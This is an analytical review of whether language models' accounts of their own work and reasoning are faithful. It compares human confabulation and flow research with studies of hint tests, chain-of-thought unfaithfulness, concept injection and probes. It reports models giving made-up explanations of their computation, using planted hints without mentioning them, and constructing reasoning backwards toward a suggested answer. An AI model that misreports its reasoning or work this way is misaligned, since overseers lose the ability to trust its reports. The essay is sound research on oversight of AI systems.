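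In *Review of Simon Høffding, A Phenomenology of Musical Absorption*, Foultier (2020) praises the interviews but finds gaps in the theory. She sees no argument for Høffding's claim that only experts with thousands of hours of practice reach the most intense absorption. Children at play can be so engrossed that they don't hear someone calling them. If they can have the same experience, it can't be a product of expertise. She also thinks Høffding is unfair to Dreyfus, whom he accuses of dualism based on a misleading quotation, and too quick to dismiss flow as a vague idea that doesn't fit musicians. The players talk about music "flowing" and being "in the zone", much as Csikszentmihalyi's interviewees did. If she is right about flow, the quartet's experiences are evidence about it, and they suggest that amnesia is the exception.

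Buttingsrud (2019), a philosopher and performing artist, makes a more relevant criticism in *S. Høffding, A phenomenology of musical absorption*. She argues that only the last two states on the list are really absorption. The others seem to her no more absorbing than chatting while riding a bicycle. On her view, blackouts occur in one of two kinds of absorption rather than one of five, though that kind is still the rarer of the two. But the evidence is what four musicians said about themselves, and a player may well underestimate how much of a concert he has forgotten.

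The musicians remembered something even of their blackouts. They could not recall what had happened, but they described the blackouts as euphoric and deeply important.

### How firm is the flow finding?

In the preface to *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety*, Csikszentmihalyi similarly described flow in general as "a landmark in memory for what life should be like". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people recall flow poorly, unless they forget only the details.

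Csikszentmihalyi thought of flow as a rare and highly enjoyable state, and it is also unclear how often researchers have studied that state. Most of the 42 studies that Abuhamdeh reviewed treat flow as a matter of degree, so that everyone is in it to some extent, and 17 of them leave out enjoyment. When one group of researchers used a popular questionnaire to sort people by whether they had been in flow, they classified 54 per cent as having been in it.

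Step 1 depends on the loss of self-consciousness, which is among the features of flow that fit these questionnaires worst. Abuhamdeh cites factor analyses, which look for a common cause behind people's answers to different questions. In these analyses, losing self-consciousness is only weakly related to the rest of flow, so someone can score high on flow overall and still be quite self-conscious. Abuhamdeh suggests that this loss may become noticeable only at very high levels of involvement, which the studies seldom captured. If so, step 1 might hold for rare, extreme cases like the quartet's blackouts, but we could infer little from it about ordinary concentration.

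*Systematically comparing methods used to study flow in sport* (2017) raises a different problem. Ten Irish athletes filled in two standard flow questionnaires after each of five competitive performances, and the researchers interviewed them about some of those performances roughly four days later. In the interviews, the athletes described both flow and "clutch" states, in which people work hard towards a fixed goal under pressure. The questionnaire items could describe either state, so a high score could mean that the performance had felt effortless or that the athlete had felt under strain.

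Brain imaging doesn't settle this. Reviews of research on the brain and body in flow disagree. In *A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states* (2024), Durcan, Holland and Bhattacharya questioned whether the experiments produce flow at all. Researchers usually choose the task, often one that participants have no particular wish to do, and keep it short. In one study, expert gamers said they needed at least 25 minutes to get into flow, but video-game experiments last about 12 minutes on average, and the blocks of sums that Ulrich and colleagues used were far shorter.

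The review *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network* reports that the default-mode network is less active in flow but works more closely with the regions that keep attention on a goal. If that is right, the network is not "switched off" during flow. But the evidence is thinner than the review's title suggests. The review counts nine studies in one place and eight in another, and two of them are studies of creativity that did not try to induce flow.

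### If later reports are unreliable, so is the evidence for flow

Jalife, Harteveld and Holmgård (2021), in *From Flow to Fuse*, point out that Csikszentmihalyi built his theory mainly on observation and on what people said about themselves. Better methods are hard to find, because measuring someone's perception during flow would almost surely end the flow, as Sinnett, Jäger and colleagues (2020) note in *Flow States and Associated Changes in Spatial and Temporal Processing*. So they tested 27 athletes and musicians just before and just after practice, asking them which of two lines had appeared first on a screen. The more flow people reported, the better they did on the second test compared with the first. But the researchers still had to ask people afterwards how much flow they had felt.

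This is a problem for anyone who uses flow to cast doubt on self-reports in general. The main evidence that absorbed people lose self-consciousness is that they say so later. If those later reports are worthless, step 1 loses its main support.

Strong evidence for step 2 would also weaken the evidence for step 1. If a climber says that she never once thought about herself on the way up, she may be right, or she may have forgotten. The worse people's memory for absorbed activity is, the more likely it is that she forgot. In the extreme case, a blackout, a cellist remembers nothing of a passage. He can't tell us whether he was monitoring it, but if he stayed in time with three other players, some process in him probably was.

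A defender can still trust what people say about how an activity felt and doubt what they say about how they did it, since people often remember that a film frightened them long after they have forgotten the plot. But the defender then no longer distrusts reports in general, and needs separate evidence about each kind.

Shortening the delay between an experience and the report of it would help. In the experience sampling method, which Csikszentmihalyi also used, people answer questions about what they are doing and feeling at random moments during the day. This interrupts them, but it leaves little time to forget. Brain scans can't replace such reports entirely, because researchers rely on participants' ratings to tell whether a task produced flow.

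### What is left of steps 1 and 2

The weak form of step 1, that absorbed people think about themselves less, is probably true. There is little evidence for the strong form, that they stop monitoring their performance, and skilled golfers and musicians report keeping track of a good deal. The strong form might be true of the movements themselves, or of rare blackouts, but the only people who could report on a blackout from experience can't remember it.

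Whether step 2 holds depends on what the performer is trying to recall. People seem to remember the *episode* well, including how it felt. Experts often remember the *content* of the activity too. Strong chess players are good at remembering positions, and Deakin and Allard (1991), in *Skilled memory in expert figure skaters*, found that skilled skaters were better than less skilled ones at reproducing short choreographed sequences. Giving the skaters another task before they reproduced a sequence made no significant difference, which suggests that they had stored it in long-term memory. However, they reproduced the sequences by skating, and might have done less well at describing the steps. Step 2 is most plausible for *motor detail*, such as how a golfer moved their arms, though even there the golfer may never have attended to it.

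A coding agent's work report is mostly about content, such as which files the agent changed and which tests it ran. Absorbed people often remember this sort of thing well, so the human evidence gives little reason to distrust that part of the report. The agent's closest equivalent to a golfer's arm movements is the computation behind each token. Its text never includes that computation, which is enough to explain why an agent might describe it badly, without appealing to flow.

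## The case that models make up their accounts of themselves

People also explain their own behaviour wrongly when they are not absorbed in anything. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

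According to Nisbett and Wilson, people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, using theories from their culture or experience, rather than by remembering how they made it. The weave of a stocking sounds like a reason for preferring it, unlike its place on the table. A sincere-sounding account that is made up to fit, rather than drawn from the process it describes, is a *confabulation*. It can still be correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

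Forgetting does not explain all of these errors. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs raised how often students gave related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

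### Observers give the same explanations

If people explain themselves from general theories, someone who wasn't there should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the woman in four ways and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not read the file said how much such details *would* influence them. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

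| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were right about intelligence, probably because everyone knows what is supposed to be a sign of it, but the observers were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

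The figures are weaker than they look, because each correlation compares group averages for only five details. A later reanalysis of the study also found evidence that readers had some access to their own reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the wider review of earlier research selective and argues that people may have answered as they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had also looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that people might do better if interrupted mid-process or coached. Their work shows that people often confabulate and how to test for it, but it doesn't show that people never know why they did something.

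### Where a model would get its theories

People have written many explanations of what they did and why. To predict such text well, a language model has to learn which reasons go with which actions, for example that drivers stop because the light has changed, or that guests enjoy a party because they like the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people use these same theories to explain their own behavior. A model that has learned them can explain its own work convincingly without any information about how it did that work.

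It is less clear why a model would learn to describe itself accurately. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on recent experiments, finds little use for self-knowledge at any stage of training. At first, models learn to predict text that people wrote, so the "I" in that text is almost never the model. If someone on a forum starts describing what they see in their mind's eye, the model has to predict what that person would write next, and its own activations don't help with that. Later, people rate the model's answers, which rewards it for knowing what people like.

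Models also train on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, where they do learn from their own text and would benefit from noticing that an approach is failing. According to the essay, though, a model can notice this by rereading what it has written, just as it could with someone else's work.

This is a reason to expect confabulation, but training often produces abilities nobody aimed for. The essay itself allows that a model might benefit from detecting when its own processing is unusual. To find out whether a particular explanation is made up, researchers have to compare it with what happened inside the model.

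### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic did this for a simple sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they looked for "features", patterns of activations that stand for recognisable things, in a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced how some features led to others. When the model added 36 and 59, it used paths that ran in parallel:

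1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrived at something near 92.
2. Another path worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model had in effect memorised, as children memorise addition tables.
3. The model then combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

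When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths.

The explanation was therefore not *faithful*, meaning it did not match how the model did the work. It also does not seem to have been *grounded*, meaning caused by the process it describes. (Below, *introspection* means self-report that is both faithful and grounded, unless a writer defines it differently.) Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing the sums. An observer who knew nothing about the inside of the model would probably also have guessed that it used the school method.

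More charitably, "How did you get that?" can be a request to show that the answer is right, and the school method does show this. A person who knew the answer by heart might give the same explanation. But anyone who took the model's explanation as a description of what it had done would still have been misled. The tracing technique also captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

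The same researchers found both accurate and inaccurate accounts of the model's work in its reasoning traces. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its trace included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found that step in its activations too. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its trace sometimes reported a calculation that they found no sign of. If it was given a suggested answer to this harder problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. These are only a few examples, but they don't fit the argument from flow well. If that argument were right, reports should be worse on fluent work, but here the inaccurate reports were on the harder problem.

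### Hints that models use without mentioning

Psychologists were giving people secret hints long before anyone gave them to models. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone, yet all of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging had played any part.

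The tests on models work similarly. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, see whether the hint changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test that Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. The prompt contained multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. Models picked up the pattern and chose the first option on new questions, but they generally gave other reasons for their choice, much as the shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings.

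The models of 2023 wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a trace before they answer. These models also used planted hints, but mentioned them in only a minority of their traces. Training a model to reason in writing was therefore not enough to make it disclose what influenced it.

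In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as another language model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. The activations therefore carried information about the hint's influence that a reader could not get from the trace. This is a problem for anyone who relies on traces, but it also means that there was something for the model to report.

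*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases in which a model answered a question wrongly, then correctly after reading "I think the answer is" followed by the correct option and "but I'm not sure". The researchers wanted only traces that did not mention the suggestion, and had to reject just three that did. Because this count comes from building a dataset, it does not estimate how often models fail to mention such suggestions. Some of the changes in answer may also have been luck, since the software picked the model's words partly at random.

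A single rate would not mean much anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where and how the model receives the cue. Some researchers also argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to try option C first, and the model then works through C properly and finds that it is right. Its trace leaves out why it started with C, but everything in it may be true. Hint tests are therefore better evidence that traces are incomplete than that they are false. The incompleteness matters most when a reader wants to know why a model did something.

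### Asking models which sentence they prefer

Tracing a computation is slow, so other researchers have looked for states of a model that they can measure exactly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used the probabilities that models give to sentences. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, as "The cats are asleep" differs from "The cats is asleep". For each pair, they measured a model's preference for the first sentence, *S*₁, over the second, *S*₂:

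ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

*P*(*S*) is the probability that the model would write the sentence *S*, so a positive result means it is more likely to write *S*₁. They then asked the model questions in words, such as which sentence was better English, and calculated a second score, ΔMeta, from how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. When a question presented both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results, in case the model tended to choose whichever came first.

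If a model can consult its own preferences, its answers (ΔMeta) should match its own probabilities (ΔDirect) better than they match another model's. But this could also happen just because other models are less similar to it. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as two that differ only in the random numbers that training started from. Across 21 models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, gave the same result.

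The models usually picked the grammatical sentence by both measures. But the two measures agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Models seem to draw on partly different knowledge when they write English and when they answer questions about it.

One objection is that "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English. A linguist who often says "who" where textbooks prescribe "whom" can still state the textbook rule without lacking self-knowledge. The test shows that a model's opinions about grammar are a poor guide to what it would write. It is weaker evidence about how accurately the model would answer questions about itself.

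### Temperature and privileged access

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model gives every possible token *i* a score, *z*ᵢ, and at temperature *T* the software picks it with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose there are only two tokens and one scores a point more than the other. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. Text written at a high temperature is therefore more varied, and sometimes strange.

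Comsa and Shanahan had a model write something and then estimate its own temperature. *Missing the Subject*, by the philosopher Zakharova, reports that the model often recognised a low temperature and could recognise a high one with additional prompting. Comsa and Shanahan count this as introspection on a "lightweight" definition, because the temperature caused the text and the text led to the correct report. The result would also meet the definition given above.

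Zakharova compares the model to someone who writes a paragraph about elephants, reads it back and concludes from its muddled sentences that they must have been anxious. They may be right, but they could have concluded the same about a stranger from the stranger's paragraph. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition that excludes such cases. A process counts as introspection only if it gives a model information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could get it with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments with temperature, models seemed to introspect by the lightweight definition but did not meet the stricter one.

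This is Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, with a limit on the resources the observer may use. It suits someone deciding how far to rely on a model's reports, because a report without privileged access adds nothing they couldn't learn elsewhere with the same resources. Such a report can still be useful. If an agent reads its execution log and correctly reports that it ran one test file out of twelve, it is not introspecting, since anyone could read the log, but its user no longer has to read it.

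The definition oddly implies that a model would stop introspecting if someone invented an accurate, low-compute way to read its activations, even if the model itself stayed the same. Temperature is also unusually hard to introspect on. The software applies it after the model has computed its scores, so the model can learn about it only from the text. A model's failure to sense temperature directly is therefore weak evidence about whether it has access to its own activations.

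### Predicting a model's states from the input alone

Other experiments do ask models about their activations, and some researchers have reported success. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two of these experiments. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and used its activations to sort the statements into two groups. They then showed the model some statements labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, apparently by reading its own activations.

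However, one version of the test sorted statements with a probe trained to detect wrongdoing. The model could do well just by identifying which statements described something wrong. Singh and colleagues shuffled the data before training the probe, so that the labels still came from the model's activations but no longer matched anything visible in the statements. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label. In another version, a simple classifier given only the input, before the model had processed it, did at least as well as the model.

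The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, was about conflicting beliefs. A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured from the activations how strongly the model held the belief it had learned in training and the one in the prompt, and asked it to predict which of three levels each belief had reached. Singh and colleagues gave the same job to a simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

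| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, belief from training | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, belief from prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, belief from training | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, belief from prompt | 42% | 50% |

The classifier had no information about whether there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on a simple cue such as how common each name is. It may have had an advantage, since its training examples came from half of a set of 900 and the model was given only 30, but this doesn't affect their point. If an outsider can work out the answer from the question, a correct answer is not evidence that the model introspected.

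Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments haven't shown that models can introspect. They make a related criticism of concept injection, in which researchers add a known pattern to a model's activations and ask whether it notices. The shuffled labels are also a harsh test because they correspond to an arbitrary combination of activations, and no one expects a person to report on an arbitrary group of their own brain cells.

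### Does introspection need a lasting subject?

Zakharova argues that current models cannot introspect, however well they do on such tests. Introspection takes time, so she thinks it requires a subject who persists throughout. She follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step in a conversation with a model is a separate event, and that different steps may run in different data centres. Derek Parfit held that what matters for a person's survival is a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and lasting intentions, with the right kind of cause. Zakharova thinks a chat history is not enough to provide such a chain, because it is only an external record that the system rereads at each step.

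However, more than the text may carry over, because the software usually keeps some of the model's activations for reuse. Zakharova could reply that the software can rebuild these activations from the text at any time, so they add nothing to the record. Her argument would then depend on what counts as the right kind of cause, which Parfit's readers have never agreed on.

Introspection probably doesn't require much persistence either. A man with severe amnesia can tell a doctor that his foot hurts, even if he will forget the conversation in a few minutes. Zakharova accepts that some readers will think a subject that exists only while a model computes a single token could still introspect, so she offers another argument. If I feel hungry, I can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me. But when a model judges its temperature from a piece of text, it is always an open question whether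 the model wrote that text.

This is a good objection to the temperature test, but it applies only to reports that a model bases on text. If its activations could cause a report directly, the model would not first have to work out whose activations they were. Experiments are needed to find out whether that ever happens.

The outcome of this debate matters little to someone reading a work report. If a model's accounts of its reasons were nearly always correct, and researchers could show that those reasons caused the accounts, then the accounts would be reliable, though Zakharova might still deny that there was a subject who knew anything. A model could also have a lasting self and still confabulate as freely as people do.

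### How far a failed test reaches

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* warns against inferring a general ability from success on one task. An animal that only needs to tell day from night may evolve sensitivity to light without being able to see colours or shapes. Failure on one task doesn't show a general inability either. A model that can't describe how it adds might still be able to tell when it is unsure of an answer, because different parts of the network may handle the two tasks, and training may have favoured one over the other. Van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence on privileged access mixed, and say that any such ability is narrow, unreliable and dependent on how researchers test for it.

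The tests also cover different kinds of self-report. The arithmetic example concerns how a model did something, the hint tests concern why, and the others concern probabilities and activations that no user would normally ask about. None of them tests whether an agent correctly reports which files it changed, and false claims about that would need a different explanation. They also don't compare fluent work with hesitant work, so they can't show that absorption makes a model's reports worse. Several used models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.

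Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests where a model's explanations are likely to be right. They expected car mechanics to describe fairly accurately how they tell an ignition fault from a carburettor fault, because mechanics learn explicit rules for this and mostly follow them. Similarly, a coding agent might say it checked the date comparison first because only the last day's sales were missing. Any programmer would give that reason, and it may well be the real one. A model's explanations should be least reliable where it has found its own way of doing something, as with the sum, because the human explanations it learned from describe a different method.

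## The case that models have some access to their own states

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, a model shows self-knowledge when it describes itself better than an observer can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the observer a strong competitor by training it on thousands of examples of the model's behaviour. They define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from one's training data. The definition covers both what a model would do in an imagined situation and what is going on inside it now.

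### Predicting one's own answers

In a typical question, a model had to predict the second letter of what it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". The researchers then had it continue the phrase in a separate conversation. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

At first, models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new tasks:

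| Model to predict | Accuracy predicting itself | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, and giving it more than 10,000 examples barely helped. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. They gave it no new questions about itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22% of the time.

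Song and colleagues object that this advantage could simply come from differences between the two models, such as their training data. Song and colleagues compared nearly identical models in their own tests, but Binder and colleagues had none to compare.

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models simulate themselves. A model would work out, without writing it down, that it would answer "Fuji", then pick out the second letter. People do something similar when they imagine reading a menu to find out what they would order. The model would be using its own machinery, which an outsider lacks, but it would be doing the task rather than observing how it does it.

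Simulation would also explain where the models failed. They could not predict the length of their answers, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. These depend on long answers, which a model probably can't work through before it writes its first token, and an agent's job is much longer still. Even with a perfect simulation, an agent would learn only what it would do if it started again, which may differ from what it did.

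### Concept injection

To test whether a model can report a state it is in now, researchers need to know what that state is. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the state. The method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. The researcher asks a model to "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it answers. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a pattern that stands for bread.
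2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that thoughts can be injected into the model's activations, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and answers it, software adds the bread pattern to its activations at one layer.
4. The researcher repeats the question without adding anything, to see how often the model raises a false alarm.

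In symbols, step 3 replaces the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is the pattern and *α* is the strength of the injection. The question is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.

Lindsey tried this with 50 random words on nine Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of them, detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials. That many trials can't rule out a 2 or 3% false-alarm rate, but a model that was guessing would have done much worse.

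The bread pattern tends to make a model write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted only answers in which the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the word. The patterns also did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, as would be expected if they simply pushed it towards saying yes.

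Even when a model identifies a pattern correctly, the rest of its answer may be confabulated. Opus 4.1 correctly connected one pattern with loudness or shouting, but it also said the pattern felt "overly intense", which the experiment can't confirm. The model also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

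### Disowning a word it did not write

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a work report, because it concerns something the model has apparently already done. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

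The models could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about something else. To find out whether they also used their earlier activations, Lindsey injected the bread pattern into the activations from before the planted word. The text stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. Injecting the pattern afterwards, while the model read the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, not only on the text.

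This is evidence against the view that a model can access its past only by rereading it. The model seems to have used activations stored from earlier in the conversation. But it was also easily fooled into claiming a word it had not written, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

An agent on a long job could lose this kind of access when its context is compacted. Its activations then come from processing a summary. The activations from the original work are gone, along with any trace they held of what the agent was about to do.

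### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated concept injection with 821 words on two large open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected the injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

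Both models were much worse at naming the word. Their most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If they had partly recognised the injected word, their mistakes should have been related to it, as "butter" is to "bread".

Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones. Qwen typically said "apple" about 12 words into its answer, but said the right word only after 15 to 43 words. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the right word much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection then pushes it towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's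 account, in which people may sense that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

Part of Qwen's detection rate probably comes from a general willingness to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its yes was not specifically about itself. Even at one of the better layers, a strong injection led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to either of these.

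A newer model was better at naming injected concepts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a technique that finds, for each word, the pattern of activations that makes the model ready to say it later. They use the term J-space for the set of states that can be built from a few of these patterns. When they injected the pattern for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the question, the model named the word in most trials. It said the word only at the point in its answer where it had to report what it had detected, so the injection was not simply making it say the word at once.

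This tests whether the model can name an injected thought more than whether it can notice one. When the researchers injected nothing and began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant". The pattern for "elephant" was already active while the model read the question, so the choice was not entirely random.

Gurnee and colleagues then divided ordinary concept patterns, like the ones Lindsey used, into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 or 7% of a pattern's variance, yet injecting it at a suitable strength led the model to name the concept almost as often as injecting the specially made patterns did. Injecting the outside part rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength. A model may therefore be able to report the content of some states quite well, but those states are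 a small part of what goes on inside it.

### How a disturbance becomes a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injection to an answer, and identifies two kinds of feature. "Gates", in later layers, push the model towards answering no and are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carriers", in layers soon after the injection, respond to disturbances and suppress the gates. Once enough gates are suppressed, the model can answer yes. Different words activate different evidence carriers, but these act on many of the same gates.

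To check this, the researchers injected a pattern but set the main gates back to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from about 40% to 10%. When the researchers started the model's answer with a yes, its success at naming the word fell less, from 58% to 46%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing an injection and naming the word are largely separate.

The ability to notice injections appeared at a particular stage of training. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, has public versions from each stage. Both after learning to predict text and after learning to imitate good answers, the model claimed to detect injections at least as often when there were none as when there were. It stopped raising false alarms, while still detecting some injections, only after preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The subject of the pairs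 made little difference. It is unclear why preference training has this effect, since none of these models had learned to look for injections.

Training may also teach models to deny what they could otherwise report. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate for fairly weak injections rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. The original model had missed 89% of these injections, so its "no" was weak evidence that nothing had been injected. If researchers injected a pattern at that strength in half of all trials, a "no" would only lower the chance of an injection from 50% to about 47%.

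Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate a disturbance. The prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a pattern at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none". Only the first token counted, so the model could not use its own earlier text as a clue. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time.

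| Model | Right place, after an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results varied greatly with the labels. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers also used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the figures for finding the right place are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

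Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. "Gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a location. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which location it reports. When the researchers gave a model gate-head outputs from an injection at one word and router-head outputs from an injection at another, it usually named the word that matched the router-head outputs. When they gave it gate-head outputs from a run with no injection, it tended to answer "none", although the router heads still carried the location.

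### Information that never reaches the report

A model can thus contain the right answer but fail to give it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured this gap as a model learned. They disturbed one of nine numbered sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the model's activations.

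Early in training, the probe was right 98% of the time and the model 11%, no better than guessing. In the released version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. The model had learned to use information that had been present almost from the start. But its accuracy was only 38% when the researchers disturbed the sentence at a slightly later layer.

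The disturbances also left traces in untrained networks with random weights. Some probes could locate the disturbed sentence from activations 256 tokens later with about 22% accuracy, compared with 11% when there was no disturbance. The disturbances were very strong, several times the size of a typical activation. Still, if a trace is this easy to find, a model doesn't need much insight into itself to report it.

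The strongest evidence against the case comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight smaller models with public weights. Ferrara altered the models' activations by removing part of them, rescaling them, adding noise or replacing them with activations from elsewhere. Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model could tell whether it had been altered. In the main experiment, the models' answers made altered runs look more suspicious than unaltered ones 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes detected the alterations with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara tried them.

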